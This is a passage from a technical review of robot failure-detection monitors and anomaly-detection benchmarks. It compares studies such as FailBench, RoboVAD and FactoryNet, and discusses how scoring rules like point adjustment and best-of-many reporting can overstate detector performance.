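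In simulation, the team tested the monitor on π0.5, a newer policy related to π0. The policy rarely failed, so they moved objects by up to 13 cm and rotated them by up to 45 degrees until 30% of attempts failed. On 77 failures and 88 successes kept out of training, the monitor's AUROC was 0.991. A monitor that used the complete hidden states reached 0.988, so the named features made alarms easier to interpret without making detection worse.

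π0.5 controlled a physical arm in two tasks, putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and stacking two cups inside a third. It failed 11 of 19 stove attempts and 14 of 22 cup attempts. The same kind of monitor reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task (95% interval 0.44 to 0.95) and 0.60 on the cup task (0.33 to 0.86). Both intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from random guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues also report the best variant for each task, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.70. They specified all the variants in advance but picked the best ones using results from these same attempts, so both figures are optimistic. Another variant, which did best on two of the three simulated OpenVLA task sets, scored 0.68 and 0.43 on the robot.

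The best variant for the stove detected 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The best variant for the cups detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first. All 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the objects, so they cover little of the variety a robot would meet in use.

### What early stopping removes

The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in these recordings show the failure. The share was 64–66% in simulated OpenVLA failures, which continued until the simulator's step limit. Ahmed and colleagues consider this difference the main reason for the lower scores.

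When an operator stops a trial early, the monitor has fewer examples of failure to learn from and less time to detect a failure during a test. If the recording ends before three seconds have passed since the mistake, and the monitor's score would have crossed the threshold at three seconds, the failure counts as missed. Stopping early can also turn a success into a labeled failure, because a robot that misses a grasp might have succeeded on its next try.

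A simulated robot that fails may keep moving until time runs out, so the length of a recording alone can reveal the outcome. To check that their monitor did more than measure time, Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of the successful ones. The monitor raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for the rule, depending on the tasks. Stopping failed attempts early removes much of this clue.

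To test whether the small number of attempts was to blame, the team cut the OpenVLA data down to the same numbers of failures and successes as in the robot data. The median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. Training the robot monitors on 14 attempts instead of 6 did not improve them.

These checks make the number of attempts an unlikely explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of stopping, because the robot and the simulation differ in many other ways and the comparison involves two different policies. A more direct test would cut the simulated recordings two seconds after each failure and score the monitor again. One simulated task, in which two arms had to lift a pot, partly supports an effect of stopping. Of the 91 failures, 58 came after both arms had grasped the pot, but the team scored only the opening frames, and the monitor's AUROC was 0.58.

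### Other monitors on physical robots

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) trained a monitor on successful demonstrations alone. The monitor uses π0.5's hidden states to estimate how much of the task remains, and compares this with the fraction expected to remain at that time. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, 50% of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the monitor estimates that 80% remains, the anomaly score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

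The team tested this monitor and several earlier ones on 600 simulated rollouts and 120 real ones. Half of the rollouts in each set were failures. A person marked when each failure occurred, and every later moment counted as failed. The AUROC in the table measures how well a monitor separates failed moments from the rest.

| Monitor | Simulation | Robot, overall figure | Robot, mean of six tasks |
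|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SAFE | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| FAIL-Detect, using hidden states | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Sentinel, consistency of plans | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The earlier monitors that did well in simulation all lost accuracy on the robot, while the progress probe's overall figure barely changed. The overall figures are labelled as averages in the paper, but they are not the means of its six task scores. They may come from pooling the moments of all tasks. The plain mean puts FAIL-Detect ahead of the progress probe, so their ranking depends on the averaging method.

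Each task had only 20 real rollouts, so the results are noisy. When the robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling any, the progress probe's AUROC was 0.26 if its training data included that task and 0.84 if they did not. Training on a task is unlikely to make the probe so much worse at monitoring it, so the gap may be due to the small sample. The probe's score also rises with elapsed time whenever the robot gets stuck, so a comparison with a plain timer would be useful here too.

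Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar drop with a stricter measure that counts only alarms raised no later than the failure. Random alarms would score at most 20% on this measure. Their monitor scored 67–75% on familiar simulated tasks and 48% on familiar real ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 39–48% in simulation and 26% on the robot, not far above chance. The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, so the lower scores on the robot may partly reflect harder tasks.

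### One policy's mistakes

The policies themselves produce the failures in these benchmarks, which makes the failures less artificial than filed screws or volunteers dropping cups. Researchers still choose the conditions that lead to the failures, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they moved the objects. A different policy can also make different mistakes in the same scene.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran the same kinds of monitor on two policies, OpenVLA and π0, using the same simulated tasks. The version of SAFE with sequence memory had a balanced accuracy of 53% on OpenVLA, close to guessing, and 87% on π0. The FAIL-Detect score they tested had 53% on OpenVLA and 86% on π0, while FIPER differed much less, with 81% and 87%. A monitor's good result on one policy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another, even on the same tasks.

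Monitors that read a policy's hidden states depend on the policy most directly, because retraining can change what those states represent. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a feature named for a movement to stay active, the arm moved in the named direction in most of their tests on OpenVLA, but it moved the opposite way in π0.5.

A monitor that uses only camera images avoids this problem, but its threshold still comes from one policy's successful rollouts. If an update makes the robot faster or changes the side from which it approaches objects, the scores of normal runs may change, and the team has to recalibrate.

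Training a monitor takes little computing. Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card. Collecting the failures takes far longer, especially as policies improve. Getting 100 failures takes about 200 rollouts if the policy fails half the time, but about 10,000 if it fails 1% of the time. The developers may replace the policy before those 10,000 rollouts are finished.

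### Successful but dangerous

The labels in these benchmarks record whether the robot completed its task. Podolinsky and colleagues mention danger to people as a reason for monitoring, but their examples of failures are failed grasps, failed placements and a lack of progress. One of the real tasks in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study is to put a knife in a bowl. If the robot swung the knife close to someone's hand and then put it in the bowl, the rollout would count as a success.

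This also affects the threshold, because conformal calibration treats every successful rollout as an example of acceptable operation. If some calibration rollouts succeeded despite a dangerous movement, and the monitor gave them high scores, those scores would raise the threshold. The monitor would then be less likely to stop the robot the next time it moved that way.

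## Whether detectors carry over to new tasks, robots and natural failures

Robots in use encounter tasks and failures that their monitors' developers never recorded. Most of the scores so far come from test runs that closely resemble the training runs, with the same robot doing the same task in the same laboratory. Three studies from 2026 measure how detectors perform when the test data differ more from the training data. *RoboVAD* holds some tasks and failure types out of the training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) runs the same detectors on videos from fourteen sources. *FactoryNet* reports attempts to transfer fault detectors from simulated arms to real ones, and from one real arm to another.

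### New tasks and new failures on one arm

*RoboVAD* contains 1,078 runs of a low-cost arm steered by remote control, 616 of them normal and 462 with at least one anomaly. Two fixed cameras filmed the arm as it moved one or several cubes into a container, stacked cubes, poured rice and put rings on a peg. The dataset labels 1,570 anomalous events of five types: failed grasps, collisions, dropped objects, failed placements, and objects that stayed in the gripper when they should have been released. A run can contain several events and still succeed.

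An event lasts 22 frames on average, about three quarters of a second, so small disagreements about its start and end matter. For the 50 runs that two people labelled independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for frames and 0.71 for failure types. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A detector that matched one person's labels exactly would still get some frames wrong when scored against the other's.

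The training runs cover only cube tasks, and their only failures are failed grasps and dropped objects. The team kept all the rice and ring runs for testing, along with the cube runs that contained collisions or failed placements. The table gives the AUROC for separating anomalous frames from normal ones.

| Detector | Training data | Familiar tasks and failures | New failures | New tasks | Both new |
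|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion network, supervised | Normal runs and marked failures | 0.946 | 0.690 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| Motion network, normal-only | Normal runs | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| UR-DMU | Runs labelled normal or anomalous | 0.885 | 0.613 | 0.718 | 0.639 |
| Jigsaw-VAD | Normal runs | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.669 | 0.576 |
| FIDeL | Normal runs | 0.563 | 0.521 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Both motion networks have the same design. Their input is optical flow, which measures how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The supervised network learns to separate marked failures from normal motion. The normal-only network learns to tell whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, to recognise artificially disturbed motion, and to fill in hidden patches. It should do these tasks badly when the motion is unusual, so its errors serve as the anomaly score.

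The supervised network's AUROC is 0.946 on familiar cases but falls to 0.667 when both the task and the failure type are new. The normal-only network, which was trained without any failures, does just as well on these new cases.

The normal-only network was trained on none of the five failure types, yet it scores higher on the held-out types (0.796) than on failed grasps and drops (0.736). The held-out types are therefore probably not harder to detect, even though the supervised network's score drops to 0.690 on them. More likely, the supervised network learned what two kinds of failure look like, which helps little in detecting other kinds. The normal-only network also scores lower on new tasks, presumably because pouring rice involves movements that were absent from its training on cubes.

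With both changes, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the pooled frames of all runs. UR-DMU averaged 0.719 when AUROC was calculated separately for each run. The pooled figure matters more for a monitor, because one threshold has to work for every run.

These losses occurred at a single table, with the same model of arm and the same cameras. FIDeL, which had an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails, was close to chance here even on familiar tasks.

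### Fourteen sources of video

Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts, 1,021 successful and 1,176 failed, from twelve sets of real recordings and two simulated ones. They kept the original datasets' outcome labels but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. By their counts, 848 of the failures (72%) occurred naturally while a policy or a remote operator controlled the robot, including 300 in simulation.

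The detectors are vision-language models that take the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and classify the attempt as a success or failure. Unlike monitors that read a policy's internals, they can assess attempts by any robot. But FailBench tests only whether they detect failures after an attempt ends, so it can't measure detection delay.

Six of the thirteen detectors are general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Two others were trained for robot work, and five were trained to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy at 0.77, or roughly one wrong judgement in four. Gemma followed with 0.75. In a second run, the two scored 0.773 and 0.768.

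GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, and nobody appears to have published FailBench results for newer models. The scores therefore don't measure how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

The table shows the two best detectors and Guardian, one of the failure specialists, on the thirteen sources that contain both outcomes.

| Source | How the failures arose | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Guardian |
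|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-rich assembly | Natural | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Varied teleoperated tasks | Natural | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Tabletop tasks on low-cost arms | Natural | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Policies tested at several laboratories | Natural | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| UR5-Fail: picking, placing, pushing | Natural | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Picking from bin to bin | Natural | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
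| Simulated Google robot | Natural | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Other simulated tasks | Natural | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| BotFails | Staged | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Deliberate grasping and positioning errors | Staged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail: household scenes | Made from successful recordings | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Clips with quality ratings | Made after recording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
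| Five robots at three universities | Undocumented | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.89 on bin picking did not carry over to assembly. In the main test, no detector exceeded 0.60 on contact-rich assembly, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks almost like one that is inserted. Reruns and cropped pictures raised Gemma's score there to between 0.61 and 0.65, but with only 124 attempts, a difference of that size could be chance.

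The detectors used only images, although four of the sources also recorded forces or sound. A force sensor might reveal whether a peg is in its hole, so the low scores on assembly don't show that the failures are undetectable.

Gemma's errors often leaned toward reporting success. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the reasoning it wrote before answering tended to default to success unless something proved otherwise. In one attempt, the gripper never closed on some grapes. They seemed to be in its jaws from one camera, but the other two showed them still on the table, and Gemma answered that the robot had succeeded. A monitor with this bias would miss failures in the most uncertain cases.

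Results on small sets can also differ a good deal between runs. Another source contains only failures, 30 scripted ones in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of them in the main test and 17 in a rerun.

### Training on failures, at home and elsewhere

On FailBench, each of the five models trained to detect robot failures scored lower than the general-purpose model it started from.

| Specialist | Mean balanced accuracy | Its base model |
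|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

RoboFAC was already unreliable on recordings from its own developers' dataset, where it labelled 28 of 30 successful attempts as failures. Its errors therefore don't show that a skill failed to carry over.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, wanted more failures than they could collect, so they made them from successes. In a simulator, they altered the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open. With real recordings, they kept the movement unchanged and either changed the written instruction, which turned a success into a failure at a different task, or replaced the final image with the first, as if nothing had happened. Including successful examples and faulty plans, they produced over 36,000 examples.

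Guardian scored 0.85 on BridgeDataV2-Fail, which consists of such altered recordings, while its base model scored 0.56. On UR5-Fail, which also comes from Guardian's developers, the scores were 0.74 and 0.58. Without these two sets, Guardian's mean score was 0.596, below the base model's 0.639, and on several sources Guardian scored close to chance.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that training on failures made the specialists worse outside their own data. But Guardian may have done worse because of the data format rather than the new robots or failures. It was trained to compare pictures taken before and after a single step of a task. In FailBench, only the two datasets from Guardian's developers use that format, and the rest are videos.

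Two results support this explanation. First, Guardian did much better than its base model on UR5-Fail, where the failures are natural and were made by a policy on an arm that doesn't appear in Guardian's training data. Second, Pacaud and colleagues report 86% accuracy for judging execution errors from before-and-after pictures on RoboFail, the source of the scripted kitchen failures, but Guardian detected 9 of the 30 kitchen failures when given the episodes as videos. The two tests don't use exactly the same examples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

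Pacaud and colleagues also used Guardian to check a real robot's work and trigger up to three retries. Over three tasks that were new to Guardian, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a checker, 28 with the untrained base model and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the figures were 9, 25 and 38. The base model got the same number of retries, so Guardian's lead over it must come from its training.

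The variety of the training failures seems to matter. The base model scored 75% on RoboVQA, which includes other robots and people doing the tasks. Training on simulated failures alone lowered the score to 66%, training on altered real recordings alone raised it to 77%, and training on both raised it to 85%.

A newer detector trained on far more examples did no better than its base model in new settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 recorded attempts. The detector's AUROC was 0.993 on 268 new attempts by the same model of robot. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside the training data, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the base model given the same inputs. That difference is too small to show that the training was harmful, but the format can't explain the lack of improvement.

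### From simulated arms to real ones

For machine data, the first obstacle to transfer is that every manufacturer names and records signals differently. *FactoryNet* combines 56,591 runs: 8,863 from a UR3 and 1,799 from a KUKA KR10, both recorded in the team's laboratory, 4,167 from the datasets voraus-AD and AURSAD, 18 from a milling machine, and 41,744 from five simulated arms.

The team sorted the signals into four roles. A setpoint is what the controller commands, effort is the current or torque the motors use, feedback is the resulting movement, and context covers conditions such as payload and temperature. For example, the first joint's commanded position is stored as "target_q_0" in AURSAD and "target_position_1" in voraus-AD, and both become "setpoint_pos_0". Shared names let one program read data from every machine, but the values can still be on different scales. The UR3 reports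 motor current in amperes, while the KUKA reports it as a percentage of the maximum.

To test transfer, the team trained a simple classifier on labelled normal and faulty pick-and-place runs.

| Training data | Test data | Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real UR3, same session | Real UR3 | Joint errors and motor current | 0.85–0.90 |
| Real UR3, same session | Real UR3 | Tool movement | 0.65 |
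| Real KUKA | Real UR3 | Tool movement | 0.51–0.67 |
| Simulated UR3 | Real UR3 | Tool movement | 0.46 |
| Simulated KUKA | Real KUKA | Tool movement | 0.50 |

A classifier trained on tool movement from a simulated UR3 arm did no better than guessing on the real UR3. This is limited evidence against training in simulation, because tool movement carries little information about faults. Even a classifier trained on tool movement from the real arm reached only 0.65. The simulator also had a known error in its controller, which added the weight of the part instead of compensating for it.

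The team then corrected the simulator for one fault, a box weighing 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. A classifier trained only on the corrected simulation detected the heavy box in the real UR3's motor current with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, up from 0.61. But the team needed real recordings of the fault to make the corrections, and a factory that has such recordings could train on them directly. The corrected simulator didn't help with a weight fault on the KUKA, where the current shifted in the opposite direction.

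Detection was worse for new fault types, even on the same robot. Training on some UR3 sessions and testing on another gave AUROCs between 0.64 and 1.00 for faults in the training data, but between 0.41 and 0.74 for other faults, mostly near chance. *RoboVAD*, which uses video, found the same weakness in its supervised network.

The structure of the task did carry over, although knowing the current stage, such as lifting or lowering, doesn't in itself reveal a fault. A model trained only in simulation to identify the stage reached 76% of the accuracy of a model trained on the real UR3. For the KUKA, the figure was 67%.

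### What the recording gives away

A detector can score well on staged failures by recognising clues to how people staged them. *FactoryNet* gives the clearest evidence of such clues. Its team recorded different faults on different days, and on the KUKA robot the date alone predicted whether a run was faulty with an AUROC of 0.94.

A classifier given the signals of normal runs, but not their dates, identified which of five KUKA sessions each run came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, where guessing would give 0.20. It still reached 0.95 after differences in speed, duration and signal level were removed. If researchers split such data at random into training and test runs, a detector can learn to recognize the sessions that contain faults instead of the faults themselves.

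For this reason the team tested within single sessions, but it still found clues that distinguished faulty runs from normal ones. In one KUKA session the faulty runs were slower, and speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. In the recordings of the heavy box, the time the gripper spent at rest separated faulty runs from normal ones perfectly, without any information about weight. The team excluded those parts of the runs from its test of tracking errors but acknowledges that other such clues may remain.

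Navasardyan and colleagues suspect a similar problem in video. They write that when researchers create a failure by editing a recording or changing its instruction, a detector can learn to recognise the procedure. Guardian's 0.85 on BridgeDataV2-Fail is consistent with this, because Guardian was trained on failures made in the same way.

### Are staged failures easier to detect?

On FailBench, natural failures seem to be harder to detect than failures that people staged or constructed. Gemini 3 Flash averages 0.73 on the six real-robot sources with natural failures and 0.81 on the four with staged or constructed ones. Gemma averages 0.71 and 0.81.

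This gap is unlikely to come from the models having learned to recognise signs of staging. As far as anyone outside Google knows, neither model was trained to detect failures in these datasets, so neither had much chance to learn how a particular team staged them. People may stage failures that are easier to see. Someone who has to stage a drop will drop the object in full view of the camera, whereas a robot that fails by itself may stop a millimetre short of its target.

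The gap may also have little to do with staging. There are only ten sources, and they differ in robot, task and camera. Gemini's scores on natural failures range from 0.60 to 0.89, a spread of 29 points, while the two averages differ by only 8 points. One source is also hard to classify, because FailBench counts its quality-rated clips as constructed failures although they show real attempts that received low ratings. Counting them as natural shrinks Gemini's gap to 4 points.

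Natural failures can leave obvious clues too. In the bin-picking videos, where Gemini scored 0.89, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. A long recording that ends with the object in the wrong bin is easy to judge, whatever caused the failure.

Navasardyan and colleagues think the visual evidence matters most. In their view, the models do well when an object's movement reveals the outcome and badly when the outcome depends on contact. They based this on reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and state that it is not a statistical finding. In an experiment that gives their view some support, cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's mean from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, 11 points, was on the simulated Google robot, but the same crops gave Gemma no improvement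 there.

*FactoryBench* suggests something similar for machine data. It gave language models stretches of robot signals and asked what was wrong. GPT-5.1, an older model that had the best score on these open questions, averaged 0.67 out of 1 on misaligned pegs and collisions with rigid objects, which cause a sharp change in force or speed. It scored zero on missing screws and on objects that the gripper released too early. It also recognised only 14% of the normal runs as normal. All the faults were staged, so staging alone can't explain why the scores differed between them.

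Even if researchers removed every accidental clue from the recordings, the staged faults in a dataset might still be easier to detect than natural ones. *FactoryBench* acknowledges that its faults are single, sudden and drawn from a fixed list, while production faults are typically gradual and combined.

### Comparisons that could settle the matter

The most direct test would compare natural and staged failures of the same type, with the same robot, task and cameras. *RoboVAD* comes close to having this data, because some of its events are mistakes by the person steering the arm and others were staged by the team. If the team released a label for each event's origin, anyone could check whether a detector finds a deliberate drop more easily than an accidental one. AURSAD's missing screws would allow the same check for machine data.

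Researchers could train one detector on staged failures and another on an equal number of natural ones, then test both on natural failures from a later session. If the detector trained on staged failures did much worse, staged failures would be a poor substitute for natural ones in training. Researchers would also have to alternate normal and faulty runs, as in the voraus-AD dataset.

An easy test for traces is to remove the failure from the detector's input and see whether the detector still flags the run. The detector could receive only the part of the run before anything goes wrong, or only the recording's length. For failures made by changing the instruction, it could receive the instruction without any pictures. A score clearly above chance would have to come from something other than the failure, though an early warning sign in the first part of a run would be a legitimate clue.

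Researchers could retest Guardian on only the first and last frames of every FailBench video. If its scores rose above those of its base model, the input format was the main problem. Some tasks would first need to be split into steps, because the last frame of a long task may not show an error made midway through.

Researchers could have people judge the same assembly videos to see whether the errors come from the videos or the models. If people also got four in ten wrong, the videos probably lack the necessary information, and models would need other sensors to do better. If people got nearly all of them right, the problem would be the models.

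## How scoring rules can overstate a detector

A detector's score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the recordings. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argued that much of the apparent progress on general time-series data may be illusory. They found recurring problems in four popular benchmarks, including ones from Yahoo and NASA. Many anomalies are trivially easy to find, too much of the data is anomalous, some labels are wrong, and anomalies cluster near the end of the recordings. None of these benchmarks comes from robot arms, but robot datasets have some of the same problems.

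### Easy anomalies, crowded data and wrong labels

Wu and Keogh called an anomaly trivial if one line of basic code could find it, such as by checking whether the signal jumps by more than a set amount. Such code solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%). They tuned the constants separately for each series, so the code is not a usable detector. But a complicated network's success on a series that one line can solve is no evidence that the network beats a simple rule.

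As a whole, voraus-AD is harder than that, since a nearest-neighbour detector averages only 0.775. Individual faults can still be trivial to detect. Even the simplest detectors separate the missed grips perfectly, and *FactoryNet*'s heavy box can be identified from the gripper's resting time.

Wu and Keogh consider one anomaly per test series ideal, but in voraus-AD's test set, 755 of 1,174 runs (64%) are faulty. A detector that flags every run therefore gets an F1 of 0.78. If F1 is reported at the best of all possible thresholds, no detector can score lower than that, because one of those thresholds flags every run. The proportion of faulty runs doesn't affect AUROC.

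Wu and Keogh's clearest example of wrong labels is a record of taxi demand in New York. Its labels mark five anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard, but at least seven other events, including Independence Day and a protest march, look just as unusual. A detector that flagged these events would lose points. When researchers stage robot faults, the labels for whole runs are less likely to be wrong, because the researchers know which faults they caused. The exact timing of each fault is less certain, as the disagreements over frames in *RoboVAD* show.

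### When failed runs last longer

Anomalies in Yahoo's data cluster near the end, probably because many systems run until they break. An algorithm that always flags the last point therefore does well. Tests of robot policies can have a similar bias, because failing rollouts often keep running after successful ones have stopped.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor can gain from this. They replaced the monitor with a clock, whose anomaly score is the number of steps so far, and set its threshold from successful rollouts in the usual way. The table compares the clock's balanced accuracy with that of FIPER, a monitor that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions, on FIPER's own five tasks. The last column includes only rollouts still running at a quarter of the maximum length. At that point the clock gives every rollout the same score, so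 its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER, at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sorting | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 1.00 | 0.97 | Too few rollouts |
| Stacking | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The clock, which uses no sensors, did at least as well as FIPER on four of the five tasks. On Stacking, the lengths of test rollouts also separated failures from successes almost perfectly, but the threshold from the calibration rollouts was badly placed.

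Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in a controlled test. They ran a different policy for 816 simulated episodes and scored the clock under two stopping rules. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode ran for a fixed time and 0.965 when successful episodes ended as soon as the task was complete.

Elapsed time is legitimate information, since a robot that takes far too long has probably failed. But an alarm based on time alone may come long after the mistake, and it needs neither a camera nor a neural network. The ranking of methods can also change with how much of the rollout is scored. On Sorting, 14 of the 15 pairs among five detectors and the clock switched order when rollouts were scored at a quarter of the maximum length instead of in full. Without the clock, the reversal is no longer statistically clear.

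### Point adjustment

Many papers on time series have used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment within an anomaly, the rule counts every moment of that anomaly as detected. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that the reasoning behind the rule is that one alert may be enough to make a person investigate.

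Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps, of which 100 consecutive steps are anomalous. A detector that flags 1% of steps at random hits the anomaly at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

On average it flags ten steps, one inside the anomaly and nine outside. The table scores that outcome with and without the adjustment.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
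| Anomalous steps counted as found | 1 | 100 |
| Anomalous steps missed | 99 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The rule counts one lucky hit in a 100-step anomaly as 100 hits, but still counts each false alarm once. Long anomalies inflate the score most. If the 100 anomalous steps were instead split into ten separate anomalies of ten steps each, the detector would have less than a 10% chance of hitting any particular one.

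In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) tested their detector on a benchmark with corrected labels, without point adjustment. They cite two studies from 2024 in which large neural networks had little advantage over simpler methods under stricter scoring.

Tests of robot policies often use a similar rule. In Agia's evaluation, a warning at any time in a failed rollout counts as a detection, but unlike under the earlier rule, any warning in a successful rollout makes that whole rollout a false positive. If every rollout lasts 100 steps, the random detector flags 63% of failures and 63% of successes, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. If successful rollouts stop after 50 steps, it flags only 39% of successes, and its balanced accuracy rises to 62%.

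### The best of many random attempts

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven proposed replacements for point-adjusted F1 on six time-series benchmarks by using them to score detectors with no skill, such as random noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes. A metric failed on a series if a no-skill detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

The table shows how often this happened on the main benchmark, an archive of 250 series that Wu and Keogh created to avoid the flaws they had found. The columns show the results of making several no-skill attempts and reporting only the best.

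| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if half the anomaly is flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With one attempt, the replacement scoring rules mostly work. With the best of three attempts, affiliation F1 fails on a quarter of the series. With the best of 41, it fails on more series than the rule it was meant to improve on, which fails on about 76%.

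Reporting only the best of several attempts can inflate AUROC because each series contains only one anomaly. A random score may happen to be high during that stretch, so its AUROC varies widely around 0.5 from one attempt to the next. Precision is harder to inflate because anomalies make up only about 0.3% of a typical series, so nearly all of a random detector's alarms are false.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On one set of server recordings, where the real detectors were strong, even the best of 41 attempts rarely came close to them. On another benchmark, the area under a tolerant version of the precision-recall curve failed on a quarter of the series. Lyu chose the six real detectors, and a stronger set might make the precision-based metrics look even better.

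A robot dataset with many separate runs gives luck less room. For random scores, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

√((a + n + 1) / (12 · a · n)),

where a is the number of anomalous runs and n the number of normal ones. With all of voraus-AD's test runs, this is 0.018, so the best of 41 random detectors would average about 0.54. With only the ten runs that have a cable on the arm, it would average about 0.70. With 11 failures and 8 successes, the numbers in Ahmed and colleagues' test of a robot putting a pot on a stove, it would average about 0.80. Nobody would knowingly submit a random detector, but someone who tries dozens of settings and reports the best benefits from the same luck.

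### Averages over faults and tasks

A benchmark with several fault types can report the mean of their AUROCs or pool all the faulty runs and calculate one AUROC. In voraus-AD, every fault type is compared with the same normal runs, so the pooled figure is the average weighted by the number of runs:

pooled AUROC = (n₁ · AUROC₁ + … + n₁₂ · AUROC₁₂) / 755.

Applying this to the scores for each fault, which *FactoryNet* lists with the run counts, gives the following results.

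| Detector | Mean of the twelve faults | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| MVT-Flow | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Variational autoencoder with sequence memory | 0.867 | 0.840 |
| Autoencoder | 0.852 | 0.860 |
| PCA | 0.800 | 0.772 |
| Older type of flow | 0.799 | 0.846 |

MVT-Flow ranks first by both the mean and the pooled score, but the variational autoencoder drops from third place by the mean to fifth by the pooled score. The variational autoencoder leads the older flow by almost 7 points by the mean but falls slightly behind it when the results are pooled. Most of the difference comes from the 11 missed grips, on which the variational autoencoder scored 1.000 and the older flow 0.476.

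Neither average shows how well a detector would do in a factory, because the researchers chose the number of runs for each fault. A score for a safety monitor should weight each fault by how often it occurs and how much harm it could cause, and neither average does this.

Scores for rare faults can be very uncertain. MVT-Flow scored perfectly on the ten runs with a cable on the arm, but that result is still compatible with a detector that misses 26% of such faults. If the missed runs were scored like normal ones, the detector's true AUROC would be about 0.87. Resampling the ten runs would not reveal this uncertainty, because every resample would also give a perfect score. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of such faults, the detector would have to catch all of about 300 faulty runs.

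Pooling different tasks can also overstate a detector's performance. Li and colleagues analysed 500 rollouts of ten simulated tasks, released with the SAFE monitor. A rule based only on which task the robot was attempting, and how often other rollouts of that task had failed, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.843, even though it was no better than chance at separating failed from successful attempts at the same task. A monitor that mostly recognises difficult tasks could therefore get a good pooled score. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's own detectors, so their result doesn't show that SAFE works this way.

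### Settings chosen on the test data

Someone who picks a threshold after seeing the test labels partly fits it to chance features of those runs. An operator can't tune a threshold this way because the faults haven't happened yet. In Grambow and colleagues' cabling task, such tuning nearly doubled the F1 score for the push against the wrist.

Other settings can cause the same problem, even when the threshold is set using only normal data. FIPER's published results use the window length and threshold type that scored best on the test rollouts. Li and colleagues instead chose these settings on one half of the rollouts and scored FIPER on the other half, then swapped the halves. Its balanced accuracy barely changed, but a score that also rewards early alarms fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the Pretzel task.

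### Cutting the recording short

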